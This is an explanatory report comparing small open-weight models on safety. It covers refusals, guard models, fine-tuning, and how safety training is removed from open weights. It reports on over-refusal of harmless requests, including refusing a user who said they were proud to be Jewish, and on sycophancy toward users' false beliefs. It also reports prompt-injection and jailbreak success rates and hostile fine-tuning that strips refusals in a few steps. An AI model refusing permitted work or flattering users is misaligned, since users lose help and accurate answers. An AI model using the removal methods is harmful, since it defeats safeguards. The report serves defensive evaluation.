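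| Model | Harmless requests refused (OR-Bench) | Harmful requests answered unsafely (OR-Bench) | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | Harmful requests answered unsafely (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.04% | 13.8% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9% | 0% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7% | 0.5% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0% |
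| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% | 0% | 12.4% |

Mistral 7B again gave more harmful answers than Gemma or Llama, but it almost never refused a harmless request. Out of 10,000 harmless requests like those in OR-Bench, Mistral 7B would refuse about 4 and Gemma 2 9B about 790.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B refused under 1% of the harmless requests and answered almost none of the harmful ones. A small model can therefore have low rates of both errors, at least on these test sets.

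Mistral 7B's harmful compliance here, 2% or 14%, is much lower than the 91% that Maddula measured. Most of the difference is probably due to the requests. Maddula's were direct demands for instructions, whereas XSTest's unsafe prompts include leading questions about social groups, which a model can answer by correcting the premise. The graders also had different instructions. None of these numbers measures how often Mistral 7B will cause harm in a business's own product.

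A rough calculation shows why some businesses might still choose Mistral 7B. Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 requests a month and 100 of them are harmful. At Maddula's plain-text rates, Mistral 7B would give about 91 harmful answers and Gemma 2 9B about 12. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Mistral 7B refused 0.06% of the prompts in BOLD, a mostly innocuous set taken from Wikipedia, and Gemma 2 9B refused 2.34%. At those rates, Mistral 7B would refuse about 60 harmless requests a month and Gemma 2 9B about 2,340. The figure of 100 harmful requests is invented, and BOLD's prompts are about people and social groups, which may attract more refusals than questions about hotel bookings. Still, a company could notice over-refusal long before it noticed a harmful answer, because legitimate customers complain.

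Over-refusal also affects some people more than others. In ToxiGen, a test set about hate speech, Llama 3.1 8B refused 16% of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who wrote only that they were proud to be Jewish. The models were often less protective of disabled people. Airavata 7B gave harmful answers to 9% of the hostile prompts about mental disability, its highest rate for any group. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that safety training data contain more examples about race and religion than about disability, although they couldn't inspect the data to confirm this.

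*WALLEDEVAL* (Gupta, Yau and colleagues, 2024) had already found that Mistral's models were poor at refusing harmful requests but good at avoiding needless refusals. Across four test sets of harmful requests, Gemma 2 9B responded safely 99.1% of the time on average, Llama 3.1 8B 98.7%, and Mistral 7B v0.3 72.2%. In another test, the models were given a mix of safe and unsafe requests and asked, in a multiple-choice question, whether they would answer each one. Mistral 7B chose correctly 76.8% of the time, compared with 73.0% for Gemma 2 9B and 60.9% for Llama 3.1 8B.

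The multiple-choice results deserve less weight than tests of real answers, because a model may not respond to a real request the way its multiple-choice answer suggests. Some of the scores also seem to reflect trouble with the format. One set had 100 pairs of safe and unsafe requests, so a model that always chose to refuse would score 50%. Llama 2 7B scored 15.5%, which is too low to be explained by excessive caution alone. It must often have chosen to refuse safe requests and answer unsafe ones, or failed to choose an option at all.

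### Different tests, different winners

Safety can also mean not inventing facts. A company that uses a model to write reports may worry about this more than about dangerous requests. In *Benchmarking Llama2, Mistral, Gemma and GPT*, Nadeau, Kroutikov and colleagues (2024) tested models on office tasks such as summarizing and translating. They used the instruct versions of the small open models and took the better score from two models per developer. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The last column gives the score for giving the same answer, usually a refusal, to every question.

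| Task | Llama 2 | Mistral 7B | Gemma | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase harmless text but decline toxic text | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Correct harmless text but decline toxic text, after the user objects to a right answer | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Recognize questions the model can't answer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Find factual errors in summaries (FactCC data) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
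| Resist jailbreaks | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Mistral 7B was the worst of the three models at refusing to paraphrase toxic text, but the best at declining questions it couldn't answer. It also kept its original answer more often when a user wrongly told it to reconsider. Based on this study, a bank that wants accurate summaries could reasonably choose a different model from a school that wants to keep insults out of a chatbot.

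The last column shows that some of these tests reveal little. Gemma got the best jailbreak score, 0.91, but a program that always printed the same refusal would have scored 0.92. Nadeau and colleagues acknowledged that this made the jailbreak results inconclusive. Their scoring also penalized correct answers in the wrong format, so each score partly reflects how closely a model followed formatting instructions.

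Gemma and Mistral models score similarly on some tests. *SafeLawBench* (2025) asked models questions about safety and the law, and both Gemma 2 27B and the 22-billion-parameter Mistral Small got fewer than 70% right. The test mainly measures knowledge, so it is weak evidence of whether either model would refuse to help a criminal.

### Are smaller models less safe?

The evidence shows no steady improvement in safety with model size, although there are reasons to expect smaller models to be less safe. A model with one billion parameters has less room to store both general knowledge and fine distinctions between harmful and harmless requests, and it may also be easier to confuse.

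*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models in English, French and Spanish, including Mistral Small 3.1 and Gemma 3 27B. Its test of harmful content used messages from users who wanted approval for something risky, such as eating fewer than 1,000 calories a day, and checked whether the model expressed concern or encouraged them. The test didn't cover bombs or hacking. The models responded safely between 70% and nearly 100% of the time. GPT-4o mini did worse than the larger GPT-4o, but smaller models from Mistral and Anthropic did at least as well as their larger counterparts. Newer models tended to beat older ones of similar size, which suggests that training has improved. Google DeepMind helped to fund the study. The study's small models were large compared with those in Maddula's test.

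Model size did not prevent sycophancy either. When users confidently stated a false belief, 10 of the 17 models, including Mistral Small 3.1 and Gemma 3 27B, became significantly less likely to correct them, by up to 15%.

In 2024 results from Gupta and colleagues, safety also depended much more on the developer than on the number of parameters. Mistral Large, with 123 billion parameters, responded safely to 75.3% of harmful requests, only three percentage points more than Mistral 7B. Qwen 2 0.5B, less than one two-hundredth the size of Mistral Large, scored 91.5%. Meta's Llama 3.1 models all scored above 95%, whether they had 8 billion parameters or 405 billion.

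Very small models may be an exception. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, tested ten models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. Prompt injection is an attempt to override a model's instructions with new ones, which an attacker may hide in a document or web page that the model reads. In this study, the researchers sent the attacks directly to the models, using 94 prompts, and counted how often the attacks succeeded against each model.

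| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 62.8% | 4B: 0% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B: 71.3% | 4B: 0% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B: 30.9% | 3B: 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5B: 34.0% | 7B: 0% |

In all four families, the smaller model often gave in and the larger one never did. A company choosing a model for a phone should therefore not assume that a safety result for Gemma 3 4B also applies to Gemma 3 1B.

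Results were less consistent on a separate set of 73 jailbreaks. Gemma 3 1B gave harmful answers in 49 of the 53 tests it completed, Llama 3.2 3B in 36 of 52, and the smaller Llama 3.2 1B in only 7 of 42. Many tests timed out, especially for Llama 3.2 1B, which makes the rates less reliable. The reversal still shows that a model that resists one kind of attack may fail against another.

Mistral 7B also scored 0% on prompt injection, but it often returned an empty reply, which Jaiswal and colleagues counted as safe. They suggest that a built-in safety mechanism blocked the answers, which is hard to reconcile with Maddula's finding that Mistral 7B complied with nine out of ten openly harmful requests. A technical fault is at least as likely. Maddula got 490 empty replies from gpt-oss-20b, reran a sample of 46 prompts with no limit on output length, and got an answer to every one. The 0% is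 therefore weak evidence that Mistral 7B can resist prompt injection.

### The 87% result for Gemma 7B

*LLM Echo Chamber* (Ma, 2024), a student project at Imperial College London, reports a very different figure for Gemma. Ma wanted a model that would readily produce vaccine misinformation for a simulated chatroom, and gave four models 520 harmful instructions. Gemma 7B complied with 454 of them (87.3%), while Llama 2 7B complied with 8.

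Ma says the Llama model was the chat version but doesn't say whether the Gemma model was the base or instruct version. Google published both, and the base version hasn't been trained to refuse, so its use could explain the whole result. The comparison would then mostly measure the effect of safety training rather than the difference between the two companies' products.

Other tests suggest that something like this happened. Gupta and colleagues found that Gemma 7B responded safely to 93% of harmful requests, and so unsafely to about 7%. Different questions and grading could explain some of the gap between 7% and 87%, but probably not all of it. Until it's known which version of Gemma Ma used, the 87% figure shouldn't count as evidence about the version a business would normally deploy.

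### What Google and Mistral did differently

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes building safety measures, including refusals, into the model at several stages of training. The developers filtered the pre-training data to reduce the risk of unsafe output. For post-training, they removed toxic or unsafe answers from the examples and added examples of refusals and hedging to discourage the model from inventing facts. Further training aligned the model with Google's policies on child sexual abuse material, dangerous instructions, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment.

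Mistral said in its launch announcement for Mistral 7B that the model had no moderation mechanism, as Nadeau and colleagues report. The company left moderation to the businesses that deployed the model and suggested a safety system prompt they could add.

The two approaches fit the results well, since a model learns to refuse largely from the examples in its post-training. Mistral 7B gave a safe answer to only 26 of Maddula's 300 plain requests, roughly as expected from a model that had learned to follow instructions but had little training in when to refuse.

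Al Hasan and Biswas also attribute the differences between model families mainly to post-training. They found that refusal behavior stayed similar from one generation of a family to the next, even when model size changed. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can test it properly. For example, Google hasn't published Gemma's training data, so outside researchers can't separate the effect of filtering from that of refusal examples.

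A model shipped without moderation can serve uses its developer couldn't foresee. A company that reviews abusive posts needs a model that will read and discuss them, and a novelist may want a convincing villain. Businesses can also add rules that suit their own products, but anyone who doesn't add rules gets the model's default behavior. A small firm that connects Mistral 7B to its website may not know that the chatbot will answer most direct requests for harmful instructions.

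In the 2024 tests by Gupta and colleagues, Mistral NeMo 12B responded safely to 83.2% of harmful requests, 11 percentage points more than Mistral's first model, Mistral 7B, but less than every Gemma, Llama and Qwen model they tested. In the agent tests in *Before Retrieval Begins*, Mistral NeMo was one of four models whose harm rates stayed between 59% and 77% even under the stricter threshold.

Google's training also doesn't make Gemma safe against a determined attacker. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) found that Gemma 3 4B gave harmful answers to more than 70% of persuasive prompts in Indian languages. The same model complied with only 7% of Maddula's direct requests in English. A low rate on direct requests mostly shows how a model responds when a careless or impulsive user asks for something harmful.

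### The newest small models

Google DeepMind reports that Gemma 4 makes major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety, with few unjustified refusals. It tested the models without external filters, which is the right method for open weights, since users can omit the filters. But the report doesn't list the test questions or give rates for harmful compliance or over-refusal, so readers can't tell whether the "minimal" violations it describes are one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

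There is little independent evidence on these models' safety. Black Diamond Consulting's *AI System Security Assessment* (May 2026) covered Gemma 4 E4B, one of the smallest versions of Gemma 4. Of the answers sent to a judge for closer review, fewer than 5% were confirmed failures, compared with 43.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's figure is far above the 0.5% in Maddula's test, partly because the consultancy divided by the number of answers under review rather than the number of all harmful requests. The assessment didn't include a Mistral model.

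*New Models, Same Vulnerabilities*, an online report by Failure First, describes successful attacks on both Gemma 4 and Mistral Small 4. Despite its name, Mistral Small 4 has 119 billion parameters, almost four times as many as the largest Gemma 4. The Ministral models are closer to Gemma 4 in size, but reliable comparisons between them are hard to find. Mistral 7B's poor results may not apply to Ministral, since Mistral could have changed its training in the two years between them.

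A business choosing between these models will learn more from running its own test. It should test the exact version it plans to deploy, with any compression applied, using both harmful and harmless requests that its customers might send. Someone should read a sample of the answers and count empty or confused replies separately from refusals.

The number of requests limits what such a test can prove. If a model gives no harmful answers to *n* independent requests, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A model with a perfect score on 300 requests could therefore still have a rate of 1%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the business would need about 3,000 requests with no failures, and the result would apply only to requests similar to those it had tried.

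## What safety can a business add, and what does ordinary fine-tuning undo?

A business that downloads an open-weight model can give it standing instructions, train it to refuse more, or run a guard model alongside it. Refusal training and guard models can sharply reduce harmful answers, but they also block more harmless requests. Standing instructions take almost no effort to add, but the evidence that they work is mixed. A business can also make a model less safe by accident, because fine-tuning it on harmless material such as maths problems or translations often makes it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

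### Safety system prompts

A system prompt is text that the business's software places before each user's message. A few sentences in it about avoiding harm can make the model more likely to refuse, without changing its weights. The paper *Mistral 7B*, by Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, recommends a four-sentence prompt that begins "Always assist with care, respect, and truth."

With this prompt, Mistral 7B declined all 175 unsafe requests in the company's own test. Jiang and colleagues don't report how many it declined without the prompt, so it's unclear how much the prompt helped. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness marked out of ten, fell from 6.84 to 6.58. For over-refusal, they give one example instead of a rate. Mistral 7B with its prompt explained how to kill a Linux process, while Llama 2 13B with Meta's prompt refused.

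Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) is less encouraging. The researchers trained their own chat version of Mistral 7B and sent it ten harmful requests. The model avoided harmful content five times without a safety prompt and four times with one. When they added a jailbreak, the model avoided harmful content only once, with or without the safety prompt. Ten requests are too few to detect a modest benefit, and the safety prompt wasn't Mistral's and was missing words. But a company shouldn't assume that a prompt alone will make a compliant model safe.

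### Training on refusals

Like developers, a company can also teach a model to refuse by adding sample refusals to its fine-tuning data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) summarizes a 2023 experiment by Bianchi and colleagues in which fine-tuning data containing about 5% refusals was often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts.

The difficulty is teaching the model which prompts to refuse. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), Gupta, Shah and Zhang gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 jailbreak prompts and sampled 64 answers to each. They kept the 2,388 prompts that produced both harmful and safe answers, and trained the model on its own safe answers to the hardest half. In a second version, they alternated these examples with harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, such as long role-playing scenarios.

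| Llama 3 8B | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless look-alikes refused | Plain harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Trained on safe answers to jailbreaks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Trained on an equal mix with harmless look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |

The first version refused almost a third of plain harmless requests, which makes it close to useless as a product. The mixed version still halved the success of jailbreaks and refused far fewer plain harmless requests, though three times as many as the original model.

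A business may also want its model to refuse requests that the developer allows. An election information service, for instance, might explain a party's policies but decline to write propaganda for it. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse political persuasion and found that the model also became more cautious in other areas. Adding pairs of harmful and harmless requests from either side of the refusal boundary made refusals more precise, but the model then missed slightly more harmful requests.

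### Training against written principles

Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, uses the model's own criticism in place of human ratings. A business sends the model a harmful request, then asks it to criticize its answer against a written principle, such as not helping anyone break the law, and to rewrite the answer. The business can train the model to imitate the rewritten answers. It can also use each original and its rewrite as a preference pair, training the model to make the rewrite more likely than the original.

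Hugging Face tried this on Mistral 7B with about 42,600 prompts, half for each kind of training. The model avoided harmful content on all ten test requests, compared with five for a similar model trained without the constitutional data. When a jailbreak was added to the requests, the first model avoided harmful content on five and the second on one. Adding a safety system prompt raised the first model's jailbreak score from five to seven, so such prompts may work better on a model that has already learned to refuse.

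These results are promising but very rough, because a model that gave harmful answers a quarter of the time would still get a perfect score on ten requests about once in 18 attempts. A version trained only to imitate the rewrites did equally well, so the preference training had no effect that this test could detect.

Adding a 15% share of constitutional data raised the MT-Bench score from about 6.25 to 6.38. Hugging Face attributes the gain to the quality of the Mistral model that wrote the answers. The company didn't test for over-refusal, which MT-Bench isn't designed to measure. A later project, *Multilingual Constitutional AI*, reports 50% more harmless outputs from Mistral NeMo 12B after similar training.

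The main attraction for a business is that it can write its own principles instead of paying people to rate thousands of answers. It still needs enough computing power to generate the data and someone to check the data, because the model sometimes failed to detect harm in its own answers.

### Guard models

A guard model filters requests and answers without changing the main model, and the company can replace the guard without any retraining.

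Many guards, including Meta's Llama Guard, learn a fixed list of harm categories during training. The list can be a poor fit for some businesses, because a question about malware may be normal on a security company's website and alarming on a school's. Newer guards apply a policy that the business writes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two such models, which reason about the policy before they classify a message.

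Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a smaller model that answers a single yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence. Shieldstral computes a raw score *z* for each of the two possible answers and converts them into a safety score:

score = e^*z*(yes) / (e^*z*(yes) + e^*z*(no))

If "yes" means unsafe, a score near 1 indicates an unsafe message. The business chooses the threshold above which it blocks a message. A higher threshold blocks fewer harmless messages but misses more harmful ones.

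Researchers often compare guards by their F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful messages that the guard flags). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a perfect guard scores 100%. The table shows some results from Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*.

| Guard model | ToxicChat, requests | OpenAI Moderation, requests | WildGuardTest, requests | WildGuardTest, answers |
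|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | 84.1% | 81.4% | 88.1% | 80.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 79.8% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 75.6% | 74.7% | 88.2% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 51.0% | 73.9% | 74.3% | 66.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 62.4% | 78.6% | 46.0% | 34.5% |

Mistral was testing its own product against competitors, but the ToxicChat score it measured for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is almost identical to OpenAI's 79.9%. ShieldGemma beat Llama Guard on two of these test sets and did much worse on the other two. A guard's score depends partly on whether the test defines harm the way the guard does, so a business should test guards on messages from its own service.

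Shieldstral fits on a graphics chip with 16 gigabytes of memory, and so does gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, according to TechInformed. Delay may be a bigger problem than memory. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI warns that its guards can be too slow and expensive to check everything on a platform. For its own services, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose what a similar reasoning model should examine. OpenAI also notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better than a guard that reasons from a written policy.

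### How many requests would a guard block?

Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 (0.1%) are harmful. If its guard misses 10% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones, it stops 90 harmful requests and lets 10 reach the model. It also blocks 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless requests.

Only 90 of the 2,088 blocked requests, or 4.3%, were harmful. If *p* is the share of all requests that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of blocked requests that are harmful is:

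*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so a filter with even a low false-alarm rate blocks far more harmless requests than harmful ones. An F1 score doesn't reflect this problem if half the test messages are harmful.

| Filter | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful requests that reach the model | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
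|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard in the example | 10% | 2% | 10 | 1,998 | 4.3% |
| Same guard, higher threshold | 30% | 0.2% | 30 | 200 | 26% |
| Guard in the example, then a slower second guard | 14.5% | 0.2% | 14–15 | 200 | 30% |
| Mistral 7B as its own filter | 0.6% | 4.4% | 0–1 | 4,396 | 2.2% |

The first three rows use invented rates. The second guard in the third row clears 90% of the false alarms and wrongly clears 5% of the harmful requests. It checks only the 2,088 requests that the first guard flagged, so a business could use a slower, more accurate model for it.

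The last row uses rates derived from Mistral's own test, in which Jiang and colleagues asked Mistral 7B to classify messages as acceptable or not. The model caught nearly all the harmful messages, but at its false-alarm rate in the test, the assistant would turn away more than 4,000 legitimate requests a day. The test set included adversarial prompts, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic could be lower.

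The model behind the guard may still refuse requests that the guard lets through. At Maddula's compliance rates and Al Hasan and Biswas's refusal rates, Mistral 7B behind the guard in the example would answer about nine harmful requests a day, and the two together would turn away about 2,060 harmless ones. Gemma 2 9B with no guard would answer about 12 harmful requests and turn away about 2,340 harmless ones. A permissive model with a guard can therefore be about as safe as a cautious model without one, and turn away about as many harmless requests.

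This comparison assumes that the guard and the model make mistakes independently. A well-disguised request may fool both, which would let more harmful answers through. Mistral warns that encoded text and very long documents make Shieldstral less reliable.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

Fine-tuning changes the weights that produce a model's refusals, even when the company's examples have nothing to do with safety. Training does not penalize the model for losing its ability to refuse unless the examples include refusals.

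Qi and colleagues were the first to show, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), that training on common, harmless datasets weakened safety, though less than training on harmful examples did. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely damage safety, and that screening the data with toxicity detectors won't catch them because they contain nothing toxic.

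Later work found the same effect in several families of small models. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on seven tasks, including maths, medical questions, coding and translation. After fine-tuning, Llama complied with an average of 20% of harmful requests, Qwen with 19% and Mistral with 79%. Their original rates on one of the three test sets were 13%, 10% and 66%. Llama's rate after fine-tuning ranged from 14% for translation to 31% for school maths problems.

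A learning rate ten times higher, which means each training step moves the weights further, usually gave better results on the task and did much more damage to safety. A business that adjusts its settings only for quality could choose the less safe model without knowing it. Earlier researchers had concluded that well-meaning users were unlikely to produce a harmful model through task training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that those researchers used safer models and lower learning rates.

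The damage may also not show up in English tests. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues trained small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on 1,000 harmless examples in nine languages. After training in Portuguese, Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before. Its compliance with harmful English requests generally fell after training in other languages. Qwen3 0.6B became less compliant in almost every case, but it also answered fewer harmless requests, so it may have just become a worse model. Scores on a general knowledge test didn't reliably show which models had become less safe.

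In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter model, on harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. A guard model flagged 5.2% of its Korean answers to harmful requests before fine-tuning and 17.9% afterwards, with no detectable change in English. The Korean rate rose by about as much when they left the Korean examples out.

They also had people read the Korean answers without knowing which model had written them. Three native speakers from outside the team each found an increase, but only about 40% to 75% as large as the guard's. One of the researchers, who read smaller samples, found no significant increase. The guard also flagged more answers to harmless questions after training, so it was probably reacting in part to a change in style. Zhang and colleagues also graded answers with a guard model, and may have overstated the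 damage for the same reason.

It is still uncertain why fine-tuning weakens refusals in particular. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that it disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that steers harmful requests towards a refusal. On this view, the model can still recognize harm, which would explain why a little extra training can restore its refusals. Nikkumbh and colleagues provide some evidence that random damage isn't the cause. When they altered the weights by the same amount as fine-tuning had, but in random directions, the Korean rate hardly changed.

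### Repairing the damage

The simplest remedy is to mix refusals into the training data. Nikkumbh and colleagues took 47 of Tiny Aya's own refusals and added five copies of each to 1,800 harmless examples. In two training runs, the guard flagged 6.2% of Korean answers to harmful requests, close to the original 5.2%. The extra examples added about six minutes to a 76-minute run on a laptop. On a test of harmless English questions that sound dangerous, the refusal rate rose from 9.6% to about 15%.

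They compared this with SafeGrad, a method that adjusts each training step to reduce its conflict with examples of refusal. SafeGrad left the Korean rate higher, at 8% to 10%, but caused no detectable rise in English over-refusal. It took about 14% longer than ordinary training. Both methods used refusals of different questions from the same benchmark as the test, so they may work less well on other kinds of harm.

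Poorly chosen safety examples can make a model less safe. Zhang and colleagues added one safety example for every 100 task examples, taking the safety examples from two public datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails. The table shows the average harmful compliance rate after training on the seven tasks.

| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task examples only | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
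| With random BeaverTails examples | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| With BeaverTails examples chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| With random Aegis examples | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| With Aegis examples chosen by DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Training on random examples from BeaverTails almost tripled Llama's harmful compliance rate. Zhang and colleagues blame noisy, low-quality examples. Their method, DataRx, is meant to find examples that teach the model something it lacks. For each harmful request, it uses the model's internal activity to measure how strongly the dataset's refusal and the model's current answer each resemble a refusal. It then selects the requests with the largest gap between the two, because the model learns little from requests it already refuses.

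In tests on Llama, Qwen and Mistral after maths training, when models complied with fewer harmful requests, they generally refused more harmless ones too. DataRx also failed to make Mistral 7B safe, since even its lowest average rate of harmful compliance was 30%. A company that needs a fine-tuned model to refuse harmful requests reliably would do better to start with a model that already does so.

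### What to test after each change

A business should repeat its safety tests whenever it fine-tunes or compresses the model, edits the system prompt, changes the guard or its threshold, or adopts a new version from the developer. If it fine-tuned the old version, it will usually have to fine-tune the new one too, which could weaken the model's refusals again.

The business should test with jailbreaks as well as the requests it used to choose the model, and in every language the service supports, including those absent from the training data. It should test the model alone and then the complete system, because a good guard can hide that the model behind it has stopped refusing.

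It helps to keep the old model's answers and send the new model the same requests. If nine of 300 answers change from safe to harmful and one changes from harmful to safe, the overall rate of harmful answers rises by less than three percentage points. But a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time if the update had made no difference, so the business would have good reason to investigate.

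Nikkumbh and colleagues recommend also running the guard on answers to harmless requests, to see whether the guard has started reacting to the new model's style. They also recommend that a native speaker read a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them. The 43 jobs they ran on rented graphics chips cost $39.60 in total, so for many small businesses the reader's time will be the larger expense.

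## Can safety training survive once anyone can change the weights?

Safety training doesn't survive a determined attempt to remove it. Anyone who has a model's weights can make it stop refusing harmful requests, usually at low cost and with little loss of ability. Researchers have tried training models to resist tampering and to forget dangerous knowledge, but outside testers have quickly broken both protections. Leaving that knowledge out of the training data has held up much better, although researchers disputed in an October 2026 paper how much of that durability is real.

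### How easily refusals come off

Ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, and a deliberate attacker can remove them far more thoroughly. Bengio and colleagues conclude that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Casper and colleagues, who include researchers at AISI, report that even the best safety training and unlearning methods they reviewed were repeatedly undone within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning, each using only a small batch of examples. An attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The altered model keeps most of its ability because the attacker only has to undo its refusals, not teach it chemistry or programming.

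Many people who would misuse a model lack the skill to alter one, but they may not need it. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already produced thousands of text models with the safeguards deliberately disabled. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that one altered copy can spread to many users. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, helped write the framework and publishes weights itself. The framework adds that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which limits the danger mainly to well-resourced attackers. This limit does not apply to small models that run on a laptop.

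### Why refusal is only a few words deep

Much of the weakness comes from safety training acting mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared base models with their instruct versions on 330 harmful requests. The instruct version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the instruct version of Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

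The base versions of Llama and Gemma, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the requests, respectively. When the researchers made the base models' answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot", these rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models could already complete a refusal, because text that opens with an apology seldom goes on to give the help requested.

Safety training could therefore look successful after changing only the opening words. To find out whether it had, Qi and colleagues measured how far the base and instruct models differed at each word, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Suppose both models have read a harmful request and the first *k* − 1 words of a harmful answer. Let *p*(*w*) be the probability that the instruct model gives to *w* as the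 next word, and *q*(*w*) the probability that the base model gives it. The divergence at position *k* is:

*D*(*k*) = Σ *p*(*w*) × log[*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*)]

The sum runs over every word in the vocabulary. It is zero if the models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more. Averaging over many requests and answers gives one value for each position.

For example, the instruct model might give "I" a 90% chance of being the first word of the answer and "Sure" a 10% chance, while the base model gives "I" 10% and "Sure" 90%. The divergence is then about 1.76, using natural logarithms. Twenty words later, the instruct model might give two possible words chances of 60% and 40%, while the base model gives them 58% and 42%. The divergence there is less than 0.001.

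The real measurements showed a similar pattern. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was far higher at the first few words than at later ones. Once an answer had begun without a refusal, the instruct model continued it much as the base model would have.

The usual training methods make this outcome likely. People who write sample refusals naturally refuse at once, rather than starting to help and then stopping. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training can rarely penalize what would follow one.

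*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason why safety training concentrates on the words that start a refusal and leaves the rest nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning puts pressure on the model's score for each correct word in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that word. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 5%, the pressure is 0.95. If it gives a later word a probability of 95%, because the refusal is already under way, the pressure is only 0.05.

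Lyu and colleagues prove this for an idealized model that becomes almost certain of each later word. In their tests on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probabilities of later words rose sharply after the opening but levelled off well short of certainty, so the effect is weaker in practice than in the proof.

A safeguard that depends on the first few words of an answer is quick to undo. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on harmful examples, its predictions changed most at the start of the answer, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews another explanation, that a model sees far more text in pre-training than in safety training, so any later fine-tuning tends to pull it back towards how it behaved before safety training.

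The evidence for shallow refusals comes from a limited number of models, many of them old. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that this evidence doesn't show that post-training changes only a model's style, or that it always leaves the model's reasoning mechanisms unchanged. But researchers still treat the problem as current. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) describes today's models as known to have shallow safety training.

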